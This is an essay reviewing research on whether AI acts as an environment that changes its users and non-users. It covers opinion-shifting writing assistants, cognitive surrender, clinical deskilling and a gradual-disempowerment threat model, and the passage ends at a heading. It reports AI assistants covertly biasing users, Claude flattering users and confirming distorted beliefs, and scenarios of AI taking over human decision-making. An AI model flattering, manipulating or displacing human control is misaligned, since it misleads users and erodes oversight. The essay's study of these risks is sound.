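The French thinker Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for efficient methods of every kind, including procedures as well as machines. According to Seron and Fynes (2026) in *Normativity and Productivism*, he argued that technique first stood between people and nature, then between one person and another, as the telephone does, and eventually became a milieu, the surroundings in which people live. Seron and Fynes apply this to AI programs that translate sign language. Deaf people sign with their gaze, face and rhythm as well as their hands, and they argue that software reduces this to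 a sequence of separate gestures. A Deaf person may therefore drop colloquial or regional signs so that the program can translate her signing. If institutions consider the software good enough, hearing people will also have less reason to learn to sign.

Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, called the final stage of this process a "radical monopoly", in which a tool is so well established that people must adapt to it or be left out. Seron and Fynes argue from theory and have no data on whether this is happening. One could check by comparing how many interpreters public offices book before and after they buy the software.

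Late in life, Illich decided that his earlier work on tools had missed something. According to Michael Sacasas, he came to believe that an age of systems had replaced the age of tools around the middle of the twentieth century. Illich never explained the distinction at length, but Sacasas takes it to mean that people cannot stand outside a system and control it as they can a tool. Illich's dating conflicts with McLuhan's view that media have surrounded people since long before the alphabet. If McLuhan is right, the history of print and clocks should be a fair guide to AI, but if Illich is right, only the past few generations offer good comparisons.

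### Sacasas on careful users

Sacasas applies these ideas to people who think they are safe because they use AI wisely. He argues that AI changes them from within even if they are careful, and that confidence in their own vigilance probably makes things worse. One of his readers, at a company with 600,000 employees, reports that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. Sacasas also quotes the writer Charley Johnson on the popular advice to ask a chatbot to argue against you. Johnson says the counterargument is as fluent and ready-made as the original answer, so people can surrender their judgement to it just as easily.

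Sacasas makes his best argument in a footnote. Pascal criticised the Stoics for imagining that a person can always do what he can do once, and Sacasas thinks people who recommend careful use of AI make the same mistake. A lawyer may check an AI's first answer carefully on Monday morning but check the fortieth less closely on Friday afternoon, particularly if the first thirty-nine were right.

However, it is hard to imagine what would prove Sacasas wrong. If users notice a change in themselves, that confirms his theory, and if they notice nothing, he can take this as a sign of how deep the change goes. *Media Ecology*, a textbook chapter, describes environments as "everything and no thing", which would make them very hard to investigate. Sacasas admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

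McLuhan's answer, which Sacasas doesn't use, was in the essay with the bath water, where he called for ways to measure exactly how a particular technology alters people's sensory thresholds. A company could test judgement in a similar way by giving AI to half its teams, chosen at random, and after six months asking everyone to rank a set of proposals without help. If the careful users ranked them as well as the people who hadn't used AI, Sacasas would be wrong about the effect of careful use.

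He recommends training one's perception through a kind of asceticism, an idea he takes from Illich. This might help a person who is losing her own judgement, but it would not help a freelancer whose handwritten letters have lost their value because other people use AI.

### Large models as markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reaches a version of the environment framing without relying on McLuhan. It rejects the idea that large models are intelligent agents and compares them to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Its central passage claims that large models belong to this family, which is a stronger claim than saying that they, like every invention, have social consequences.

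One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), writes on his website that an idea can pass from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology, such as writing or printing, changes how this happens. Shalizi therefore regards a language model as a new form of information retrieval more than as a mind. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises this view, describing models as systems that reorganise the products of human culture and return "lossy" representations of them, with some detail missing, as in a compressed photograph.

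Prices and official forms also leave out information. The price of wheat condenses what thousands of farmers, millers and speculators know into one number, and a benefits form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes. Both affect people who had no part in creating them. Someone who has never traded wheat pays more for bread when the price rises, and a family that fits none of the boxes may get no money. Neither the market nor the form has aims, so examining them for hidden ones would be useless.

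The comparison also makes it easier to answer Williams. Markets and bureaucracies surround people at least as thoroughly as television does, but it is widely understood that laws shape them and that some people profit from them. People can call the housing market an environment and still debate who should own houses.

Farrell and colleagues are less convincing about agents. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as "self-motivated agents in the making", yet companies now build coding agents on these models. A model could resemble a library while a product built on it acts more like an agent, just as a stock exchange is a market but the firms that trade on it are agents. Some AI systems also do more than condense what people have already done. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* cites a move that the Go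 program AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing it.

### Four criteria for an environment

These writers disagree about a good deal, but their work suggests four criteria for calling a technology an environment, and a given technology may not meet them. The first is that it affects people who don't use it, as when drivers make a walker look suspicious. The second is that it is hard to stop using. The third is that it changes the user's preferences or judgement, and the change persists when the product is switched off. The fourth is that people barely notice it, as a fish doesn't notice water, or assume it simply exists, as Postman's students assumed of the alphabet.

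Each of these four features is a matter of degree. Low visibility should count only alongside evidence of another feature, because people overlook many things that don't affect them, and an influence that nobody can detect may not exist. A technology can have all four features and also serve a purpose its user could have stated beforehand, so a product can do exactly what its buyer wants while acting as an environment for other people.

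Winner would probably object that such measurements come too late. He compares researchers who study the "impacts" of technology to people who get up after a bulldozer has rolled over them and measure the treadmarks. His criticism is fair for changes in judgement, which take time to appear. But before buying a system, an organisation can at least list who will be subject to it without using it, and ask what they would lose by refusing.

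| | Spillovers on non-users | Exit cost | Change in preferences or judgement | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Strong | High | Considerable | People see the clock but forget that the hour is a convention |
| Electricity | Strong | Very high | Hard to separate from new opportunities | Until the power fails |
| Pocket calculator | Slight | Low | Only in arithmetic | No |
| One person's private chatbot | Slight | Low, apart from habit | Possibly large | For the user, yes |
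| AI screening of job applicants | Strong | High for applicants, lower for the employer | Possible in recruiters and applicants | For applicants, often |

#### Clocks, electricity and calculators

A person without a clock still has to reach the shop before it closes. Before the railways needed a common timetable, British towns set their clocks by the sun, and Bristol was about ten minutes behind London. Today anyone who ignored the agreed time would soon lose a job. People also eat lunch because it is one o'clock, whether or not they are hungry. McLuhan told Playboy that a businessman is a servomechanism of his clock, meaning that the man adjusts himself to the device. Yet a wristwatch is also a tool. It does what its owner wants, and she can take it off whenever she likes, but she still has to live by the time everyone else keeps.

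Electricity is similar. A household that refuses it can no longer buy ice from a cart, because its neighbours' refrigerators have put the seller out of business. A power cut is an anti-environment, since people discover within an hour how much they depend on electricity. It is harder to judge whether electricity changed what people want. They go to bed later than they did by candlelight, but perhaps they always wanted to stay up and couldn't afford the candles.

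The criteria can exclude some technologies. The pocket calculator scores low on them, although Winner includes it among the devices that have become part of who people are. Its users may get worse at long division without changing their minds about what is worth calculating. They know when they are using one, and leaving it at home delays them by a few minutes. Its use hardly affects other people, except perhaps the teachers who have to set different exams.

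#### A private chatbot and a screening system

Suppose a retired man consults a chatbot every evening about books, letters and family quarrels, and tells nobody. No employer expects this of him, and he could stop tomorrow with little difficulty. The only other people affected are his relatives and perhaps a friend whose advice he no longer seeks. By the first two criteria, the chatbot is plainly a tool. But if Sacasas is right, it may be changing the man's taste and judgement in ways he would find hard to notice.

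His case shows the difference between two meanings of "environment". McLuhan and Sacasas mostly mean something that alters perception, which could happen to one person alone. Farrell and colleagues mostly mean an arrangement that organises what many people know and do, and one man's evening habit doesn't do that. A researcher would look for the first effect by testing the man's judgement, and for the second by comparing a whole market or institution before and after. Private use could still have the second effect if enough people did it. If ten million people consulted the same model just as privately, they might all start reading the same books, a change publishers would notice even if the readers didn't.

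Suppose a large employer receives 5,000 applications for a post and buys software that shows its recruiters the 50 it ranks highest. The software is a tool for the employer, which bought it for a stated purpose, can check how well the people it hires perform, and can cancel the contract. The applicants never use the software, but they cannot avoid it without giving up on the job, and a rejected applicant may never learn that a program made the decision. Postman said in 1998 that computers left ordinary people "increasingly mystified by the decisions made about them".

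The system could become an environment for the employer too. If most companies in a trade bought the same product, applicants would learn to write for it, and human readers would learn less from their CVs. If applicants also used AI to apply for more jobs, personnel departments could not return to having people read every application. The company would still own a tool that did what it was bought to do, but the company could no longer work without it.

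Recruiters who see only the 50 names on the list might also come to accept the program's standard for a good candidate, because they would have nothing to compare it with. An employer could guard against this with fairly little work by asking them to read 100 of the rejected applications, chosen at random, before they look at the list.

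## Evidence that AI changes its users and people who do not use it

Asking recruiters to read rejected applications first makes sense only if a program's choices can change a recruiter's own judgement. Researchers have tested this kind of influence since at least 2023, often by giving people an AI that is biased or wrong and watching what they do. They know a good deal about the effects during and shortly after use, but much less about lasting effects or effects on people who don't use AI.

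### Opinions people pick up while writing

In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some people an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, these people's opinions leaned towards the side the assistant argued for, and 500 independent judges saw an effect on their posts too. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), they were about twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that supported that side.

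People may have reasonably changed their minds because the assistant gave them good arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up study for *Science Advances*, as Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). They asked 1,485 people to write a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions in favour of testing, each about 24 words long, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

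The people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's view, on a five-point scale, than the people who wrote alone, as if about half of them had moved by one answer. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This supports Charley Johnson's warning, quoted by Michael Sacasas, that people may refuse all of an AI's suggestions and still reach a conclusion they wouldn't have reached alone. However, people who turn down a suggestion have still read it, and autocomplete is hard to avoid reading.

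In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased AI assistant moved towards the AI's, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not. The researchers told some participants about the bias beforehand and others straight afterwards, but neither made any difference. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the AI had influenced them.

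The researchers measured the shift only in the short term, so nobody knows whether it lasts. They also built in the bias on purpose, and an ordinary email assistant may have a weaker bias or several conflicting ones. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, thinks deliberate bias is "a very plausible scenario".

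The opinions moved in whichever direction the researchers chose, so someone was responsible for the result and could have chosen differently. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly reports that AI advice that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotypical, while advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed the tendency. These results are hard to reconcile with McLuhan's view that a medium has its effects regardless of content. But the list and the autocomplete suggestions gave the same arguments for testing, and the suggestions changed opinions more, so the form also mattered.

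### Accepting an AI's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. These puzzles have correct answers, so mistakes are easier to identify than in opinions about fracking. Each also has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

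In the first of the three main experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 121 had no AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People with AI got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with AI also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly if the chatbot had been wrong more often.

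Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a calculator a defined task, where the person keeps thinking about the problem. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about four times in five. That figure overstates how much the chatbot misled them, because its wrong answers were tempting ones that many would have given anyway. People without AI also got more than half the questions wrong. The fall of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, though it includes people who had the chatbot but never opened it.

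The same figures show that surrender can improve people's scores. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it scored about five points higher overall than people who didn't. If they had behaved the same way with a less accurate chatbot, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions before it did more harm than good. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible, but knowing when to stop is difficult.

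Payment and immediate feedback can help people get better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong advice. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. But those who used the chatbot regularly still got only 41% of questions right when it was wrong, up from 27% without the payments and feedback. Much office work doesn't offer immediate feedback. For example, a manager who accepts a mediocre plan from an AI may not learn for a year that it was mediocre.

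Some experts defer to AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done better if they had deferred to it more. But the paper also cites a trial in which bad AI advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy, so expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to follow AI advice.

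Cognitive surrender can be explained without calling AI an environment. A sailor with a faulty compass also steers confidently in the wrong direction, and needs a better compass. Shaw and Nave go further and call AI a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Their experiments show that people rely heavily on AI when they have access to it, but participants' own reasoning may have stayed intact. In the second and third experiments, everyone answered one question without AI. Among participants with no time limit or payments, 47% and 42% respectively answered it correctly, close to the 46% for people in the first experiment who never had AI.

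### Skill after the AI is switched off

A longer test comes from medicine, where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that points out likely growths, and used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795) and the three months after (648). The share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

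This was an observational study, and the patients before and after were not quite alike. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference would have made any decline in skill look smaller. Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, or make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. The true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

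*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no longer distinguishable from the first. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout.

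Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But learning may have hidden a loss in Norway, since the less experienced doctors had practised for about another 17 months by the last phase. Three of the seven also performed 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a different study as reassuring because detection without AI did not decline over time. But that study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that ordinary learning complicates its result too.

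Hospitals also have to weigh a possible loss of unaided skill against the benefit of the AI. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which such a system raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the system running might gain more than it loses, but it would then depend on the system being available and working, much as programmers depend on compilers.

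People can also carry an AI's mistakes into their own work. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports medical-themed experiments in which people who had classified tissue images with a biased AI's advice repeated its errors when they worked alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased. These experiments, from 2023 and 2024, come closest to showing a change that persists when the product is switched off. But the tasks were unfamiliar and participants had no settled habits in them, so a radiologist with 20 years' practice may be harder to influence.

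### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied influence in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked for Anthropic, and another co-author, Raymond Douglas, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

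One Claude model discarded conversations unlikely to matter, and a stronger one rated the problem in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild, and telling a user that he is right about a government plot counts as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

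The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate problem of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed too enthusiastically with what users already believed.

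Far fewer conversations contained evidence of harm that had already happened. Users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and most of these users still held the beliefs. In 0.018% of conversations, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and came back upset that it hadn't sounded like them. These counts miss anyone who regretted a message without telling Claude, and anyone who never realised there was something to regret.

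Sharma and colleagues also had no comparison group. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist might have got an equally confident answer from a friend or a magazine quiz. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they do not know why. Different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more trusting.

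Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe problems. This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that markets will punish badly controlled AI because its mistakes make it a worse product. Customers who enjoy being told they are right may not see flattery as a mistake. A developer could still treat it as a design fault and train the model differently, but users might then rate the model lower.

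The study's rating scale for dependence also helps distinguish using AI as a tool from depending on it. The scale ranges from people who use the AI as "one tool among many resources" and get on normally without it to people who cannot get through the day without it. Sharma and colleagues found severe dependence in more than one conversation in 10,000. By this measure, Claude is a tool for most people but not for a few, which fits Huahai's idea that "tool" describes a way of using a product. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat every lost skill as disempowerment, and they see none in someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas would be different, because she needs that skill to assess her patient's condition accurately.

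### People who never used the AI

A person who has never used Claude could still lose a relationship because of it. In one study of Claude conversations, the user beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Some users ended relationships over beliefs that Claude had confirmed. The study's only information about the other person comes from the user's account, so it cannot provide an estimate of how many people this has harmed.

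The Polish patients were similarly non-users, since every examination in that comparison took place without AI. If the decline was real, it affected people whose doctors had been using AI on other patients.

The Freelancer.com study remains the best evidence of a spillover, because it measured one in a real market. Readers elsewhere may also find it harder to judge people by what they write. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, including in politics and law, and investigates how this changes the way readers see writers and their opinions. If an assistant makes a hesitant councillor sound certain, a resident who has never used AI may overestimate how firmly the councillor holds a view.

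#### Better stories that are more alike

Some effects appear only when one compares many people's work. In a 2023 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote short stories with varying amounts of help from AI. The AI's ideas made individual stories better. But, as Sarkar notes in *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), people who had seen even one of those ideas wrote stories closer to the average of their group. Someone who read 20 of these stories might start to find them familiar.

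Sarkar describes similar results from other kinds of work. In an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of those with ChatGPT kept about 90% of what it wrote, and their ideas varied less than those of colleagues without it. In another experiment, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more similar ideas and felt less responsible for them. Programmers who saw an AI's suggestions chose more predictable names in their code, even when they had no way to accept the suggestions. None of these studies repeats the story experiment exactly, and all used models that are now old, but they make it less likely that the narrowing was limited to short stories.

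Sarkar adapts McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message" and calls convergence "the message of AI". But McLuhan expected automation to bring back the variety of handicraft, because a programmable machine could make 80 different car tailpipes as cheaply as 80 identical ones. A language model could likewise write 80 very different stories if asked. A publisher who wanted variety could give its writers different models or instructions, a remedy that suits the tool framing. An individual writer has little reason to do this, since her own story has improved.

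Shared hiring software could cause a more harmful kind of sameness. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject about one good applicant in 400. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistakes, all five will reject the same 30%, even though no employer has become worse at choosing staff. Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Researchers would have to follow the same applicants across employers to find out where.

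### How AI scores on the four criteria

| | Best evidence | What is only suggested | Could a tool account explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers on non-users | Handwritten letters lost value on Freelancer.com | Missed adenomas in patients examined without AI; relationships ended on a chatbot's advice | Partly, but no single person's use caused the letters to lose value |
| Exit cost | Some employers assess staff on AI use | Lost pay or promotion for people who refuse | Yes, as an employer's decision |
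| Change in preferences or judgement | Biased assistants shift opinions in the short term | Lasting changes in opinion, taste or skill | Mostly, as a result of biased design |
| Low visibility | Participants deny the influence, and warnings don't reduce it | The same lack of awareness in ordinary use | Yes, as a hidden defect |

These experiments can tell us least about exit cost, because participants who ignored the AI lost only its help with the task. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the AI once or not at all. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, but this doesn't show that exit cost is high, because people may be able to give up a product easily even if they use it every week. A researcher could measure exit cost more directly by comparing the pay and promotion of similar employees at the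 same firm who do and don't use AI.

The evidence on judgement mostly fits the view that tools carry their makers' choices. If an assistant's slant changes users' opinions, a regulator can require its maker to test for the slant and reduce it. The failed warnings count against relying on users to be careful, since participants who knew about the bias were influenced just as much. The cover letters are harder for any version of the tool account to explain. Even if the tool had written flawless, unbiased letters, a tailored letter would have become weaker evidence that the applicant had made an effort.

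## The argument that humans could lose control gradually

Freelancers whose cover letters lost value on Freelancer.com could still sell their programming. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers a society in which AI supplies everything most people could sell, either better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues think these people would lose influence as well as wages, even if nobody built a power-seeking AI. Their argument can be summarized in five premises.

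1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI can take over that work, including much of the thinking and deciding, so the need for people declines.
3. As it declines, people's deliberate means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, weaken too.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse, so people cannot count on one of them to repair the others.
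5. At some point the loss becomes effectively irreversible.

The early stages of a gradual loss of control would look like success. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its summary of work by Kulveit and colleagues, imagines a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders and a politician who wins elections with AI advisers. Their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find they no longer understand the systems that run a public service well enough to change them.

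The paper's conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. It also says the process could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of land, food and energy, and institutions that had stopped serving them might use these for something else.

### Unneeded, dependent or changed

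People who call AI an environment tend to conflate three ways humans could lose influence. Humans may become unneeded or dependent, or their wants and perceptions may change.

Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The horses had not come to rely on tractors, and their preferences had not changed.

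Dependence can develop while people are still needed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. It gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm an answer can do grows as the user becomes more trusting. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a similar process in government. Officials come to regard human deliberation as slow, so they delegate more decisions, lose the ability to make them, and eventually can't contest the system's decisions. The account is theoretical and set in about 2049. Studies of doctors who use AI during colonoscopies are the nearest thing to a test of it, and they disagree about whether skill declines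 at all.

McLuhan, Postman and Sacasas worry mainly about changes in what people want and perceive. Kulveit and colleagues share this concern in their discussion of culture, where they say AI might produce ever more addictive entertainment and later use the same methods to persuade people. But even their argument about culture depends partly on whether human work is needed. A culture that left its members unable to work used to die out or lose ground to others. If machines do the work, a culture can harm its members and still prosper. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that rejects much of the paper, calls this a great point.

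The economic and political premises rest almost entirely on people no longer being needed. Most of the experiments on users therefore provide little evidence for or against them. Showing that a biased writing assistant can shift someone's opinion of fracking, for example, does not help predict whether her employer will still need her in ten years. The remedies also differ, since Sacasas's training of perception would not help people whose work is no longer needed, and a guaranteed income would not restore anyone's judgement.

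### A state that lives on taxing AI

Governments today depend on taxes from working people's wages and purchases, so they have a selfish reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably content. They also need clerks, police officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse an order.

Suppose AI takes over most of this work. Wages fall, and the government raises its money from the companies that own the AI. New data centres add to future revenue, but new schools no longer do. Ministers can ignore the public more easily, because a general strike would hardly inconvenience them and software has replaced many of the officials who might have objected. This could happen without any ill intent, since ministers would only have to respond to the people and firms they depend on, as they did before.

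*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, compares this with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. Those two countries illustrate the argument better than poor ones would, because they show that people can live comfortably without much influence.

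Norway, the obvious counterexample, was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs its people to work, and it taxes them heavily. No country has yet been able to do without its people's labour, so past cases are only partial tests of the argument.

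Economists have begun to work out how such a state could fund itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) draws on work by Korinek and Lockwood, who expect governments to redistribute mainly through consumption taxes while labour's share of income is falling. Unlike many taxes on capital, a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage investment. But it may fail once AI does nearly everything, because AI systems could by then absorb much of what the economy produces, and a tax on what people buy would miss that output. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes how firms can avoid taxes on profits by moving profits and intellectual property abroad.

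The position paper recommends that governments pass a token tax, a levy on the fragments of text that AI models process, before they lose the incentive to. The tax would provide money for citizens, but it would also make the state more of a rentier, because more of its revenue would come from machines. Universal basic capital, a proposal to give every citizen a stake in the economy, might protect citizens' influence better. A government that wanted the money would have to take it from its owners, and people would notice that more than a benefit that failed to keep up with prices. But the owners would still rely on courts to uphold their claims.

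The tool framing can describe most of this process, since tractors and software that replaces a tax clerk are both tools. But it leaves out a government's loss of interest in its citizens, which is neither a defect in the software nor a misuse of it.

### Whether societies need people, and for how long

The first premise makes no claim about AI, so it fits any framing. One objection is that societies look after many people whose work they don't need, including pensioners and people with severe disabilities, which suggests that affection and law also protect people. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the relatives and voters who insist on this care are themselves needed. Another objection is that institutions may not serve ordinary people even now. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to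 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites, the citizens generally lost. The premise survives this finding, because it holds only that things would be worse if nobody needed the public, but the finding is a reason for caution about how much influence people have left to lose.

The second premise conflicts with comparative advantage, an old idea in economics. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. Noah Smith, an economics writer whom Mohseni discusses, argues that people could likewise keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Smith allows for one exception. If AI owners can turn energy into more computing, they might find it profitable to starve people and build more AI.

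Mohseni uses a model from bargaining theory to ask how much people must contribute. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes resources more productive, so people can be as well off as they were before AI with a smaller share. If it makes resources five times as productive in human hands, they need a fifth. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that share only if

x < d + c

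where x is the share people need, d is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on them, and c is the damage they could do if cooperation failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. If 30% of output depends on people, leaving them a fifth can be worthwhile. At 10%, it isn't, unless they could also destroy more than another 10%. Comparative advantage guarantees that people contribute something, but it doesn't guarantee that they contribute enough.

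Meeting the condition is not enough either, because an AI with the stronger bargaining position can pay people only what keeps them working. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gains nothing from the deal. People keep their leverage only where the AI has no other supplier. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do well for a long time, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

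The model doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. Mohseni assumes it will, but acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The model mostly measures whether people are well off, while Kulveit and colleagues care about whether they have influence. The model treats AI as a party with its own goals, but Mohseni explains how to restate it for AI that remains a tool. The other party is then the people who control the AI, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. So the tool framing can fully express the second premise, as long as it includes the owner as well as the user.

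### Owners, voters and courts

Many critics accept that wages may disappear but deny that human influence would disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the income would go to the people who own the capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it at more than 50%. The essay expects power to become extremely concentrated but doubts that everybody would lose it. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and the essay doubts that they would compete so recklessly that they lost control themselves if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The essay's guess is that a world where AI is aligned and all humans still lose influence is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe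 from misaligned AI.

In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one of its co-authors replied that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. A critic answered that companies still work largely for their shareholders' benefit. This is convincing about who gets the money, since shareholders receive dividends whether or not they follow what the company does, but it is weaker evidence about who makes the decisions.

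This dispute changes little for someone who owns no shares, because she has lost her influence whether it went to machines, to a system nobody directs or to forty billionaires. The critics therefore weaken the third premise for the people at the top but leave it largely intact for most people. Who gains the influence still matters a great deal for policy, because a government that acted in time could tax or prosecute forty billionaires, or break up their companies.

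Law is another possible protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers worries about gradual disempowerment by saying that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Sahoo agrees that people would keep their votes but thinks real power would have moved elsewhere by then. Mohseni asks who would enforce a law in people's favour once they had no leverage. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the law is a constraint built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment. If a few human officials enforce it with powerful tools, the problem of the billionaires returns.

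The tool framing only partly covers the third premise. It can describe a rigged voting machine or a program that gives a minister bad advice, but it is less suited to describing an honest election that decides very little.

### Advisers that are on people's side

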